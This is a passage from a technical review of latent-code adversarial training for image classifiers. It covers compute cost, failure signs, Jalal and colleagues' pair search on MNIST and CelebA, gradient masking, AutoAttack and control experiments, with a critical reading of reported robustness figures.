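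Qian and colleagues note that finding the examples takes most of the time in adversarial training. To estimate roughly how much time a generator adds, suppose a forward and backward pass for one batch takes 1 unit of time for the classifier and $g$ units for the generator. A search of $T$ steps then takes $T$ units in pixel space and $T(1+g)$ units in latent space. The final update takes another unit for each full batch of examples.

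| Training method | Units per batch | With $T=5$ and $g=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $1$ | 1 |
| Standard adversarial | $T+1$ | 6 |
| Latent examples only | $T(1+g)+1$ | 21 |
| Half clean, half latent | $T(1+g)/2+1$ | 11 |
| Pixel loss plus latent loss | $T(2+g)+2$ | 27 |
| TRADES with both penalties | $T(2+g)+3$ | 28 |

Latent-code adversarial training therefore takes about three and a half times as much computation as standard adversarial training in this example, and using both attacks takes four and a half times as much. The half-and-half mix needs less computation than latent examples alone because only half of the batch needs a search.

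The estimate assumes one start per image, stored codes and a running time proportional to the number of passes. It also assumes that a backward pass to the weights takes no longer than one to the input. It leaves out a final decoding, which is needed because the last step changes the code and the generator must produce the image again before the weights can be updated. Wong and Kolter's pseudo-code includes this extra pass. If a forward pass takes half the generator's running time, the extra pass raises 21 units to 22.5 and 27 to 28.5.

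Reducing the number of attack steps saves the most compute. Training with a one-step latent attack takes 5 units, less than standard adversarial training with five steps. One-step training also gave Lin and colleagues higher clean accuracy, so a longer search may not be worth the extra compute when the goal is accuracy on real images. A warm-up of ten epochs of ordinary training, out of 30 in total, also cuts the compute for five-step latent-only training by almost a third.

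Inversion can take more compute than training. With AdvMix's 2,000 optimisation steps per image, inverting an image takes at least 6,000 units on the same scale, compared with 420 for twenty epochs of latent-only training. For a single training run, a fast encoder may therefore save more time than any change to the attack.

The generator must also be trained, and this took roughly half of the total training time in two experiments by Wong and Kolter. On CIFAR-10, they spent 22 hours training the conditional VAE and 28 hours on adversarial training, using one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. For lighting changes in photographs of indoor scenes, the generator took 16 hours and adversarial training 12 hours on a Quadro RTX 8000. Their CIFAR-10 generator is far smaller than the classifier, so $g$ was probably well below 1 there, and each latent step would have taken little more compute than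 a pixel step. With a large StyleGAN or a diffusion sampler, $g$ could be far above 3.

### Failures and their signs

Most problems show up in four accuracy scores on held-out images: on the real images, on their reconstructions, under latent attack and under pixel attack. Recording the loss before and after each search also helps. If the search hardly raises the loss, the classifier is in effect training on plain reconstructions, with many times the usual computation. The classifier may already handle the nearby images well, or the search may be failing because the steps are too small or the gradient has vanished. A longer search from several random starts can distinguish these cases.

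A classifier that learns the generator's artefacts improves on reconstructions while it gets worse on real images. How performance on each changes between checkpoints is more informative than the gap between them at the end of training. A gap alone is not enough to conclude that the latent attack caused it, because ordinary training on the same reconstructions produced a larger gap in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

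Generators that are built for one class or given the class label can leak that label to the classifier. For example, a generator for fives may leave a different kind of blur from a generator for sixes, and the classifier can learn to identify the digit from the blur. One warning sign is higher accuracy under a latent attack than on clean images, which Xiao and colleagues found on MNIST. They used a conditional VAE, which receives the correct label as an input, and their latent-trained classifier labelled 98.6% of clean test digits correctly but 99.7% of digits altered by a one-step latent attack. Leaked labels could explain this, but so could generated digits that are more typical than real ones. Giving the generator a wrong label on purpose and checking whether the prediction follows the label or the visible digit would be more informative than measuring accuracy on reconstructions without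 the attack. The second test wouldn't separate the two explanations, since the generator would still receive the correct label.

A weak generator can also lower accuracy without leaking anything. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues' latent-trained classifier had a clean accuracy of 78.9%, against 91.8% for ordinary training and 80.7% for standard adversarial training. They report that even small changes to the latent code blurred the images, so they limited the latent radius to 0.1. In such cases, a better generator is likely to help more than a different loss.

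Xiao and colleagues also tried replacing the generator with a pixel attack restricted to the directions in which images of the same class vary most. With the top 100 directions on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose to 96.2%, higher than with ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it only matched ordinary training.

Sometimes the latent loss falls steadily while pixel robustness stays near zero. Lin and colleagues' latent-only classifier with five-step training labelled just 0.25% of reconstructed test images correctly under a 50-step pixel attack. This is the expected result and no sign of a fault in the code, as Xiao and colleagues' Gaussian model shows mathematically. When the data lie exactly on the manifold, latent training multiplies the fitted variance along each latent direction by

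$$\left(\frac{1+\sqrt{1+4/\Lambda}}{2}\right)^2,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the latent budget and shrinks as the budget grows. It leaves the variance in every other direction unchanged, so the model gains no tolerance for changes that leave the manifold. The remedy is to add a pixel term to the loss, if pixel robustness is a goal at all.

A weak pixel attack can hide this problem. The same classifier from Lin and colleagues scored 21.7% against a single-step attack, which might be mistaken for partial robustness. Checks during training should therefore use an attack with many steps, even if the training attack has only a few.

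## Searching for pairs of latent codes

The latent attacks described so far start from a training image and raise the loss against its label. For their Robust Manifold Defense, Jalal and colleagues designed a search that needs neither an image nor a label. It looks anywhere in the generator's range, the set of all images it can produce, for two codes whose images are close together but make the classifier respond very differently:

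$$\max_{z,z'}\;\|f_\theta(G(z))-f_\theta(G(z'))\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|G(z)-G(z')\|_2\le r$$

Here $f_\theta$ returns the class probabilities. Gradient ascent updates both codes, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the distance limit. Jalal and colleagues call this the "overpowered attack" because the search can choose both images, while a real attacker has to start from a given one.

On the circle from the earlier examples, suppose the limit is 0.299, the distance between two images whose codes differ by 0.3. Take a classifier whose score is 20 times the first pixel. The two images in the best pair lie on either side of the class boundary at $\pi/2$, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 95.2% and 4.8% for the positive label. If the score is just the first pixel, the best pair is the same but the probabilities are 53.7% and 46.3%. Both classifiers label every image on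 the circle correctly, so the search measures how abruptly a classifier's probabilities change rather than whether it makes mistakes.

Jalal and colleagues designed the search to test invert-and-classify, their name for classifying an image's reconstruction instead of the image itself. The version that cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% keeps one of the two images fixed. The earlier figure of 55% comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018).

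### The distance limit

The limit $r$ comes from the triangle inequality. Suppose every real image $x$ lies within $\eta$ of the generator's range, so some code $z$ satisfies $\|G(z)-x\|\le\eta$. An attacker changes $x$ into $x'$, at most $\varepsilon$ away. If the defence rejects inputs that are further than $\eta$ from the range, an accepted $x'$ also has a code $z'$ within $\eta$, and

$$\|G(z)-G(z')\|\le\|G(z)-x\|+\|x-x'\|+\|x'-G(z')\|\le 2\eta+\varepsilon.$$

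Without the rejection rule, $x'$ can be up to $\eta+\varepsilon$ from the range, so the last term grows to $\eta+\varepsilon$ and the total becomes $2\eta+2\varepsilon$. Jalal and colleagues use the smaller limit to attack a face classifier and the larger one in their training objective. If a classifier responds similarly to any two generated images within $2\eta+2\varepsilon$ of each other, a permitted change to a real image can only slightly alter its response to the reconstruction.

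This protects a system that classifies reconstructions, as long as inversion finds the nearest code. A classifier that receives images directly needs more:

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le\|f(x)-f(G(z))\|+\|f(G(z))-f(G(z'))\|+\|f(G(z'))-f(x')\|$$

Training on pairs lowers only the middle term. The other two terms compare an image with its reconstruction, and the classifier's outputs for these can differ even when the two images are close, as adversarial examples show.

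In experiments on CelebA faces, an ordinarily trained gender classifier labelled 97% of the real photographs correctly but only 84% of their reconstructions. Inversion alone therefore changed the label from right to wrong for at least 13% of the photographs. After training on pairs, the figures were 97% and 90%.

The limit in that experiment was also too tight for the argument to apply. Jalal and colleagues set $(2\eta+\varepsilon)^2$ to about 2.46 for colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, with values from −1 to 1. Even if $\varepsilon$ were zero, $\eta$ could be at most 0.78, so the generator would have to reconstruct every real photograph with a typical error of about one brightness level out of 255. Few generators come close to that accuracy, and the drop to 84% makes it unlikely that this one did. Its range probably lies too far from most real faces for the triangle inequality to cover them.

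### Training on pairs of digits

Agreement within pairs is no guarantee of correct labels, since a classifier that gives every image the same answer agrees with itself perfectly. Training therefore needs labelled images as well. On MNIST, Jalal and colleagues alternated pairs with standard adversarial training:

1. Train a classifier for 200 epochs against pixel attacks with an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.5, using 40 steps of PGD.
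2. Run the pair search for 500 updates, with a VAE decoder as the generator, to find 50 pairs.
3. Take one gradient step to lower the average cross-entropy between the two predictions in each pair, multiplied by 0.01.
4. Run five more epochs of standard adversarial training.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about ten times. Keep the classifier with the highest robust accuracy on 5,000 images set aside from the training set.

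The whole procedure uses only about 500 pairs, compared with about 50 extra epochs on 55,000 digits. Jalal and colleagues attribute the pairs' effect to a gap in the first stage, where standard adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training digits but levels off at about 90% on the test digits. The pairs are not based on any training image, so they can still mislead the classifier. Jalal and colleagues suggest that training on the pairs moves the weights out of one local minimum, and that the pixel training then settles in a better one.

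They do not test this explanation. A plain gradient step with their learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight of 0.01 would hardly change the classifier. However, they name Adam as the optimiser, and Adam rescales gradients, so the actual step may have been larger. The obvious control is to run the same loop without the pairs, or with small random changes to the classifier's weights in their place. Without this control, they can't rule out that the extra rounds of training and selection account for some of the improvement.

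Training on more pairs made the results worse. Jalal and colleagues tried three, five and eight epochs of pixel training between batches of pairs, and five worked best. They attribute the harm from extra pairs to the overfitting to artefacts mentioned earlier, but the loss on the pairs may also contribute. A classifier that confidently predicts "3" for every image brings that loss to zero, even though its accuracy is no better than guessing. The labelled digits in step 4 counteract both problems, so the classifier needs enough training on them between batches of pairs.

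The final classifier received the test digits directly, without inversion. All three methods in the table trained with a radius of 1.5.

| PGD attack on the test digits | Standard adversarial | TRADES | With pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 1.5, 40 steps | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| Radius 1.5, 100 steps | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| Radius 2.5, 40 steps | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
| Radius 2.5, 100 steps | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

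Jalal and colleagues describe the gain as 8% over the initial classifier and at least 5% over the best earlier method. By their own figures, the gains at the training radius are 6.3 and 4.4 percentage points. They report no clean accuracy for MNIST, so it isn't clear whether the pairs raised or lowered it.

### Doubts about the result at radius 2.5

Increasing the radius from 1.5 to 2.5 lowers accuracy by 13.8 percentage points for standard adversarial training and 22.3 for TRADES, but by only 1.05 for the classifier trained with pairs. If the last figure is accurate, hardly any test digit has its nearest neighbour misclassified by that classifier between those two distances. Nothing in the procedure explains why ten steps on generated pairs would remove such neighbours when thousands of steps against pixel attacks did not.

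A failure of the attack would produce the same numbers. PGD relies on the classifier's gradient, so if that gradient is close to zero or misleading, a larger budget hardly helps. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the signs of a misleading gradient. The 100-step attack provides little reassurance, because it follows the same gradient as the 40-step one. Choosing the final classifier by its accuracy under PGD could even favour a version on which PGD fails.

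*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes one way this can happen. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish on images that the classifier gets right. The paper's attack, FAB, approximates the class boundary by a flat surface and steps towards the nearest point on it, so rescaling the scores has no effect. FAB also looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so a single run gives robust accuracy at every radius. It would suit this case well, but Jalal and colleagues report only PGD.

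High $\ell_2$ robustness on MNIST has a precedent. Mądry and colleagues found "quite good accuracy" at an $\ell_2$ radius of 4.5 for a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 0.3. But changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 8.4, so that network's training allowed changes well beyond 4.5, whereas the classifier of Jalal and colleagues never trained on changes with an $\ell_2$ norm above 1.5.

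Some robustness claims can be checked without running an attack. Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, says another defence's reported accuracy of over 60% on MNIST is impossible under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than always guessing the most common digit, which is right about 11% of the time.

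A radius of 2.5 in $\ell_2$ norm is too small for that trick, but a similar argument puts an upper bound on robust accuracy. If two test digits with different labels are less than 5 apart, an attacker can move both to the midpoint between them, where the classifier can be right about only one. Counting such pairs, with no digit used twice, gives a minimum number of errors for any classifier. If that number exceeded 4.79% of the test set, the reported accuracy of 95.21% would be impossible. A lower number would not show whether the reported accuracy is correct.

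No one seems to have independently tested this classifier. Athalye and colleagues say they did not evaluate the adversarial training in the 2017 version of the work, and the later experiments that reuse the pair search target other defences. Jalal and colleagues published their trained networks, so anyone could run FAB on them. Until someone does, the figures at both radii are best read as upper bounds, and the one at 2.5 could fall a lot.

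### Results on faces

For CelebA, the generator was BEGAN, an early GAN that makes small face images. After 10,000 iterations against the ordinarily trained gender classifier, the search produced pairs with different predicted labels 57% of the time, counting only pairs that met the distance limit. The average KL divergence between a pair's two predictions was 2.47.

Jalal and colleagues then trained on real faces and pairs together. For each update, they ran 500 steps of the pair search and added the distance between the classifier's outputs for the two images to the ordinary loss. When they ran a new search against the resulting classifier, it gave the two images different labels in 22% of pairs, with an average divergence of only 0.08. Clean accuracy stayed at 97%.

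Some pairs with different labels will always remain unless the classifier gives every generated face the same label. The codes fill a single connected space and the generator is continuous, so a path of codes connects any two faces without a jump in the image. If the two faces have different labels, the prediction changes somewhere along the path, and images on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close. Training can make the change gradual but can't remove it. The fall in divergence is therefore a better measure of success than the 22%.

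The other tests on faces all put inversion in front of the pair-trained classifier:

| Test | Ordinary classifier | Ordinary, with inversion | Pair-trained, with inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Pair search | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| FGSM, budget 0.1 | 0% | 80% | 77% |
| PGD, budget 0.05 | 0% | 70% | 84% |
| PGD, budget 0.1 | 0% | 62% | 75% |

Training on pairs improved robustness to PGD but slightly reduced it against the larger single-step attack. The table has no results for attacks on the pair-trained classifier alone, so it doesn't show how much of the robustness comes from the classifier and how much from the inversion. Inversion takes many gradient steps, which makes it hard for an attacker to get a useful gradient through the whole system. Defense-GAN's early results had looked good for the same reason. The 0% for the pair search with inversion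 is also puzzling, since Jalal and colleagues write elsewhere that none of these pairs misled the complete system. They explain that inverting a generated image returned a slightly different code.

### Pairs that cross a class boundary

The pair search tends to favor regions where the classifier's prediction changes, and a generator may produce images there that don't clearly belong to any class. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) proves a version of this for real data that form several well-separated groups. If the generator is continuous and its codes come from a mixture of fewer normal distributions than there are groups, it must place appreciable probability on points that the real data almost never contain. With one normal distribution and two groups, for example, it also generates points that connect the groups.

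Jang and colleagues saw such bridges in two-dimensional toy data and found that the bridges also harmed invert-and-classify. After each point was moved by 0.2, inversion should have returned it to its original position. With too few normal distributions, the points instead ended up an average of 0.65 to 1.52 away, depending on the dataset, which is farther than if they had not been inverted at all. With one distribution per class and a separate starting point in each, the average error fell to between 0.15 and 0.44. Using one distribution per class might also help the pair search, since keeping both codes within the same class's distribution would make their images less likely to belong to different classes.

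Jalal and colleagues noticed that many of their pairs of faces were ambiguous even to people. This is not necessarily a fault, because two nearly identical, ambiguous faces should get nearly identical predictions, and training on them teaches the classifier to be less certain about such faces. A pair is a problem when a person would give its two images different labels.

Morlock and Wang (2020), in *MAD-VAE*, object that latent attacks often change an image's true class. In one of their examples, the attack turned a digit into a different one, although the $\ell_2$ distance between the two images was only 3.82. Such changes can give training examples the wrong labels, and they make accuracy under the attack hard to interpret. Morlock and Wang suggest a tighter limit or a different measure of distance, but leave the problem open.

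The attack on Defense-GAN would have allowed their example's change of 3.82, since its limit of 0.0051 per pixel comes to a total $\ell_2$ distance of 4.0. Some of the 97% of digits that counted as successful attacks may therefore have become other digits, which Defense-GAN then labelled correctly, but nobody has counted how many.

However, the objection could help Morlock and Wang explain a poor result for their own defenses. They had modified Defense-VAE, which uses a VAE to clean incoming images, and their versions beat it under all six standard white-box attacks they tried. But under the attack of Jalal and colleagues, the original kept 33.5% accuracy, while the modified versions kept between 27.3% and 32.9%. They suggest that changed digits may explain why their versions did worse, but they did not check how many digits had changed for each version.

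Training on pairs needs no labels, but the objection still applies because the training assumes that both images deserve the same answer. This assumption fails for the best pair on the circle, whose two images have different true labels, so the training penalises a classifier that gets both right. The risk is smaller for the CelebA faces, since paired images typically differ by about two brightness levels. For digits, people could label both images of each pair without seeing them side by side, and training could leave out pairs whose labels differ.

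## Testing the trained classifier

Latent-code adversarial training may improve a classifier in one respect and harm it in another, so a claim of improvement needs several measurements: accuracy on real images, on reconstructions, under pixel attacks, under latent attacks, and under kinds of change not seen in training. Accuracy on real images matters most to anyone who will use the classifier. Accuracy on reconstructions is the baseline for measuring a latent attack's effect. If a classifier labels 85% of reconstructions correctly and 80% after the attack, the attack accounts for only five of the 20 percentage points of error.

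Each figure also needs a comparison with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. Bunzel found published accuracies for the exact architectures of only 90 of 186 robust models and used related architectures for another 94. On CIFAR-100, the average loss of clean accuracy was 17.5 percentage points with these substitutes and 14.0 without them. Training the comparison network oneself avoids this problem.

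Small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. At 95% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 test images and 0.7 with 1,000. Results also vary between training runs. A reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper objected that readers could not judge statistical significance from its tables.

### Attacks stronger than the training attack

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack can miss permitted changes that would cause an error. The bound is least informative when the test repeats the training attack, which the classifier has learned to resist. Training with single-step attacks can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness suddenly falls to near zero while clean accuracy stays high, and a single-step test may not detect this.

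A stronger attack searches the same permitted region more thoroughly, with more steps, more random starts or a different loss. A larger budget enlarges that region and so tests a different claim. More steps alone may achieve little. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that the loss levels off after a few steps when the step size is fixed. The tester should therefore vary the search in several ways until accuracy stops falling.

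It is harder to know whether an attack is strong enough in latent space than in pixel space. Buzhinsky and colleagues started their attack from 12 points per image, but warned that no experiments had confirmed that PGD works as well in latent space as on pixels.

### Misleading gradients

Misleading gradients can make a weak classifier look robust, a problem called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes. Some defences include an operation with no useful derivative, some add randomness, and some run so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Seven of nine defences without a mathematical guarantee at a 2018 conference depended on such gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

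Scaling up the raw scores, as described earlier, can remove the cross-entropy gradient because of rounding. Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by 10 in raw score, so the wrong class has a probability of about 0.00005. Multiplying both scores by 11 lowers that probability to about $10^{-48}$, which rounds to zero in single-precision arithmetic. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD can't change the input. Croce and Hein found nearly this situation in a published CIFAR-10 network, which kept 79.7% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack but only 40.2% when they added attacks of other kinds. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary classifiers for voting data, so the problem can occur without a deliberate defence.

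Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient succeeds more often than one that uses it.
- An attack with an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points, finds errors that the gradient search missed.
- A much larger budget hardly increases the attack's success.

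The unlimited-budget test needs careful interpretation in latent space, because a perfect classifier would resist a search of any size if each class has its own generator and no generator ever produces examples of another class.

A classifier can have misleading gradients without showing any of these signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network and had passed all five checks. On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained network had 50.9% accuracy under PGD without the noise and 60.6% with it. When they averaged the gradient over 25 noise samples at each step, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT), accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%. This is below the 50.9% without it, so the noise had made the network less robust.

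Plotting the loss around an image can provide further evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows a loss surface so spiky that plain gradient descent had little chance of finding adversarial examples. A smooth surface is much weaker evidence. Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded PGD attacks on small clothing classifiers and found that adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves and gradient directions even though their robust accuracy differed substantially.

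If a system processes images before classifying them, the attack must account for that step. Athalye and colleagues run the step normally in the forward pass and replace it with a differentiable approximation in the backward pass. If the step returns nearly the same image, the approximation can be the identity function. In their reply to reviewers, Lin and colleagues added a test in which the system first projected images onto the manifold. Three reviewers gave the result little weight because the attack ignored the projection.

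### AutoAttack and current practice

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove the need to tune attacks by hand. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under all four.

1. APGD-CE maximises cross-entropy with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point found.
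2. APGD-T uses the same procedure to aim at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.
3. FAB-T is the FAB attack described earlier, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
4. Square Attack changes the image at random and keeps changes that help. It uses no gradient and evaluates the classifier up to 5,000 times per image.

The scale-free loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its simplest form, with raw scores $s_i$ and $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge s_{(3)}$ the three highest, it is

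$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{s_y-\max_{i\ne y}s_i}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}}.$$

Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the ratio, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. The formula needs at least three classes, so the tester has to modify it for two-class tasks such as detecting a smile.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0% under APGD-T. On another, FAB-T found no errors, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. The four attacks need to be very different because one can find errors that another misses. Croce and Hein still call AutoAttack a minimal test, because a particular defence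 may need an attack designed for it.

AutoAttack is still the usual reference point. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it also lists the best known figure, which may come from a stronger attack. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) combine AutoAttack with PGD at 10, 20 and 50 steps and a further attack. They train every method three times with the same architecture and schedule, and report running time and memory use. One fast training method averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points between runs. At least one run had probably collapsed, which reporting only a single successful run would have hidden.

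AutoAttack can be too weak to test defences that use a diffusion model. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies that found this and instead uses 200 steps of PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 random samples at each step. The review *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that TRADES can mask gradients at some batch sizes, learning rates and values of $\beta$, so even established training methods need checking.

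AutoAttack can also be too strong to distinguish between classifiers with little pixel robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used FGSM and PGD for its main comparison because AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10%. The same could happen when comparing a latent-only classifier with an ordinary one, in which case smaller pixel budgets would be more informative.

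*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) ranks attacks by how close they come, across all budgets, to the best result any attack has achieved. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write attacks on published defences when given the paper, the code and 1,000 images.

AutoAttack covers only norm-bounded pixel changes. APGD's step-size rule and the DLR loss should also work in a latent search, since they require only a gradient and a projection.

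### Latent attacks through the training generator

Using the same generator for training and for the test attack favours the classifier that was trained with it. The training and test examples then come from the same set of images, with the same artefacts and gaps. A classifier that has learned to ignore that generator's artefacts will do well on this test even if it handles real variation no better than before.

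The test may also make other classifiers look worse than they are. One reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper asked whether the latent attack might mostly exploit odd behaviour of the generator, which a classifier has no reason to handle. Buzhinsky and colleagues saw signs of this problem on CelebA, where, in one setting, about half of the smallest latent changes that caused an error produced visible artefacts.

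Testing with a second generator, preferably of a different type, helps correct for both effects. If training used StyleGAN, for example, the test could use a normalising flow. The same latent radius can produce very different changes in two generators, so the tester should choose radii that change the images by similar amounts and ask people to check the labels. If the trained classifier's advantage disappears with the second generator, it probably came from the first generator's artefacts or limits.

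Two generators trained on the same photographs may still miss the same variations. Photographs collected independently, in other places or by other people, can include those variations and contain no generator artefacts. However, testing on them measures average performance under natural variation without searching for the worst case, so it supplements the latent attack.

### Latent robustness and clean accuracy

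Buzhinsky and colleagues turned the usual robustness measures into latent-space ones. The simplest are accuracy on newly generated images, on reconstructions, and after random changes to a code. Two more use a gradient search. Latent adversarial accuracy is the share of images for which the search finds no error within a given radius. Latent adversarial severity is the average size of the smallest change that causes an error:

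$$\mathbb E\,\min\big\{\|\Delta\|_2/\sqrt{k}\;:\;f(G(z'+\Delta))\neq y\big\}$$

Here $z'$ is the shrunken code from the paper's noise formula, and $k$ is the number of entries in it. Higher severity means a more robust classifier, despite the name. Both measures can start from reconstructions or from newly generated images.

They trained five small classifiers on each of three datasets. The results for predicting gender on CelebA, with latent severity measured from reconstructions, were:

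| Training | Clean accuracy | Pixel severity | Latent severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.0972 |
| With visible noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.0957 |
| With augmentation | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.0914 |
| One epoch only | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.0801 |
| With noise and augmentation | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.0828 |

Latent severity followed clean accuracy almost exactly. Training with noise more than tripled pixel severity but did not improve latent severity. The results on photographs of bedrooms and churches were similar. On MNIST, pixel and latent robustness rose together, but the latent changes were large enough to reach codes outside the generators' training range.

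Buzhinsky and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial examples might be useful for training. The correlation between latent robustness and clean accuracy is weak evidence for this, because they trained no classifiers on such examples, and a more accurate classifier may need a larger latent change before it makes an error. They also used noise instead of PGD to train the robust classifiers. Test results should report latent robustness next to clean accuracy, because an increase in one may only reflect an increase in the other.

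### Control runs

Even a real improvement may not come from the worst-case search, so control runs change one part of the training at a time to find the cause.

**Random latent samples.** This run replaces each gradient search with a random change to the same latent code. The random changes should be as long as those the search found; otherwise the comparison will vary both distance and direction. Stutz et al. and Gowal et al. ran versions of this control, with mixed results.

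Training methods should be compared at equal computing time. In the earlier example, standard adversarial training could run for 3.5 times as many epochs as latent-only training in the same computing time, or it could use a longer attack or a larger network instead. Training settings should match too. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, keeping a running average of the weights raised PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 50.5% and lowered clean accuracy by three points, while adding only about 1% to the training time.

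**Ordinary training on the original images** shows how much accuracy is lost by training on reconstructions instead, which can't be determined from Lin and colleagues' results. A reviewer of their paper asked for a similar comparison of robustness between standard adversarial training on the full set of photographs and their combined method on projected photographs.

Adding ordinary generator samples to the training set, without searching for worst-case ones, shows how much of the gain comes from extra data. This run should use as many generated images as latent-code adversarial training does. If the generator learned from photographs that the classifier never saw, another run should train the classifier on those photographs directly.

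When a method combines pixel and latent attacks, the variety of attacks may matter more than the latent space. The same reviewer suggested combining pixel attacks with rotations and shifts, or with several norms, to test this.

| Claim | Test that would support it |
|---|---|
| More accurate on photographs | Real test images and repeated runs, compared with ordinary training on the original photographs |
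| Robust to small pixel changes | AutoAttack at a stated budget, plus an attack designed for the method |
| Robust to changes in content | Latent attacks through a second generator, with labels checked by people |
| Robust to unfamiliar changes | Kinds of change absent from training, and independently collected photographs |
| The worst-case search causes the gain | Random latent changes of the same length |
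| The gain is more than an effect of extra data | The same number of generated images, added without a search |
| Worth the computation | Standard adversarial training with the same total computing time |

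## Accuracy and pixel robustness compared with standard adversarial training

With a good generator, adversarial training on latent-space examples tends to raise clean accuracy but gives almost no protection against pixel attacks. Standard adversarial training, which uses pixel attacks, provides that protection but usually lowers clean accuracy.

### An example on a line

Suppose every image has two pixels, $(x_1,x_2)=(z,0)$, and its label is positive when $z$ is positive. The classifier computes the score $s=x_1+5x_2$ and predicts positive when $s>0$. It makes no mistakes on these images because $x_2$ is always zero, so the weight of 5 has no effect and $s=z$.

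An attacker who can alter pixels can move an image off the line. From the image $(1,0)$, a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of $1/\sqrt{26}=0.196$ reaches the class boundary, and nearly all of that change is in the second pixel. A latent attack with a radius of 0.3 reaches only $(0.7,0)$, where the score is still 0.7.

Training on the latent example doesn't repair the weakness. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the pixel value it multiplies, and the second pixel is zero in every image the generator can produce, so the loss never changes the weight of 5. An $\ell_2$ pixel attack of size 0.3 moves the image to $(0.941,\,-0.294)$, which the classifier gets wrong, and training on that point does lower the weight. With logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, a single update gives:

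| Example used for the update | Weights afterwards | Pixel distance from (1, 0) to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 5) | 0.196 |
| Unaltered image | (1.269, 5) | 0.246 |
| Latent attack | (1.232, 5) | 0.239 |
| Pixel attack | (1.592, 4.815) | 0.314 |

All three updates raise the first weight, which pushes the boundary away a little. The latent attack does this no better than ordinary training, and the effect fades as the loss approaches zero. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, would also shrink the 5 in this linear example. It is evidently not enough in deep networks, since ordinarily trained networks that use it still fail under pixel attacks.

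Real images have many more directions like the second pixel. With ten latent numbers and 784 pixels, 774 independent directions lead off the manifold. If the classifier had a weight of 5 in each of them, a change of 0.007 would reach the boundary.

### The same effect in a Gaussian model

Xiao and colleagues' Gaussian model leads to the same conclusion and also describes how pixel training differs. In it, the images of two classes are normally distributed around $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with a shared covariance matrix. Along each principal direction of this matrix, the classifier's weight is the mean divided by the fitted variance, $\mu_i/\lambda_i$. A direction with very little variance can therefore get a large weight even if the classes hardly differ along it.

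Latent training multiplies the fitted variance of every latent direction by the same factor, as described earlier, and leaves the others alone. Pixel training multiplies each variance by

$$\left(\frac{1+\sqrt{1+4/(\Lambda\lambda_i)}}{2}\right)^2,$$

where $\Lambda$ is now the Lagrange multiplier for the pixel budget. This factor is largest where the variance is smallest, so pixel training cuts precisely those weights that rest on thin evidence.

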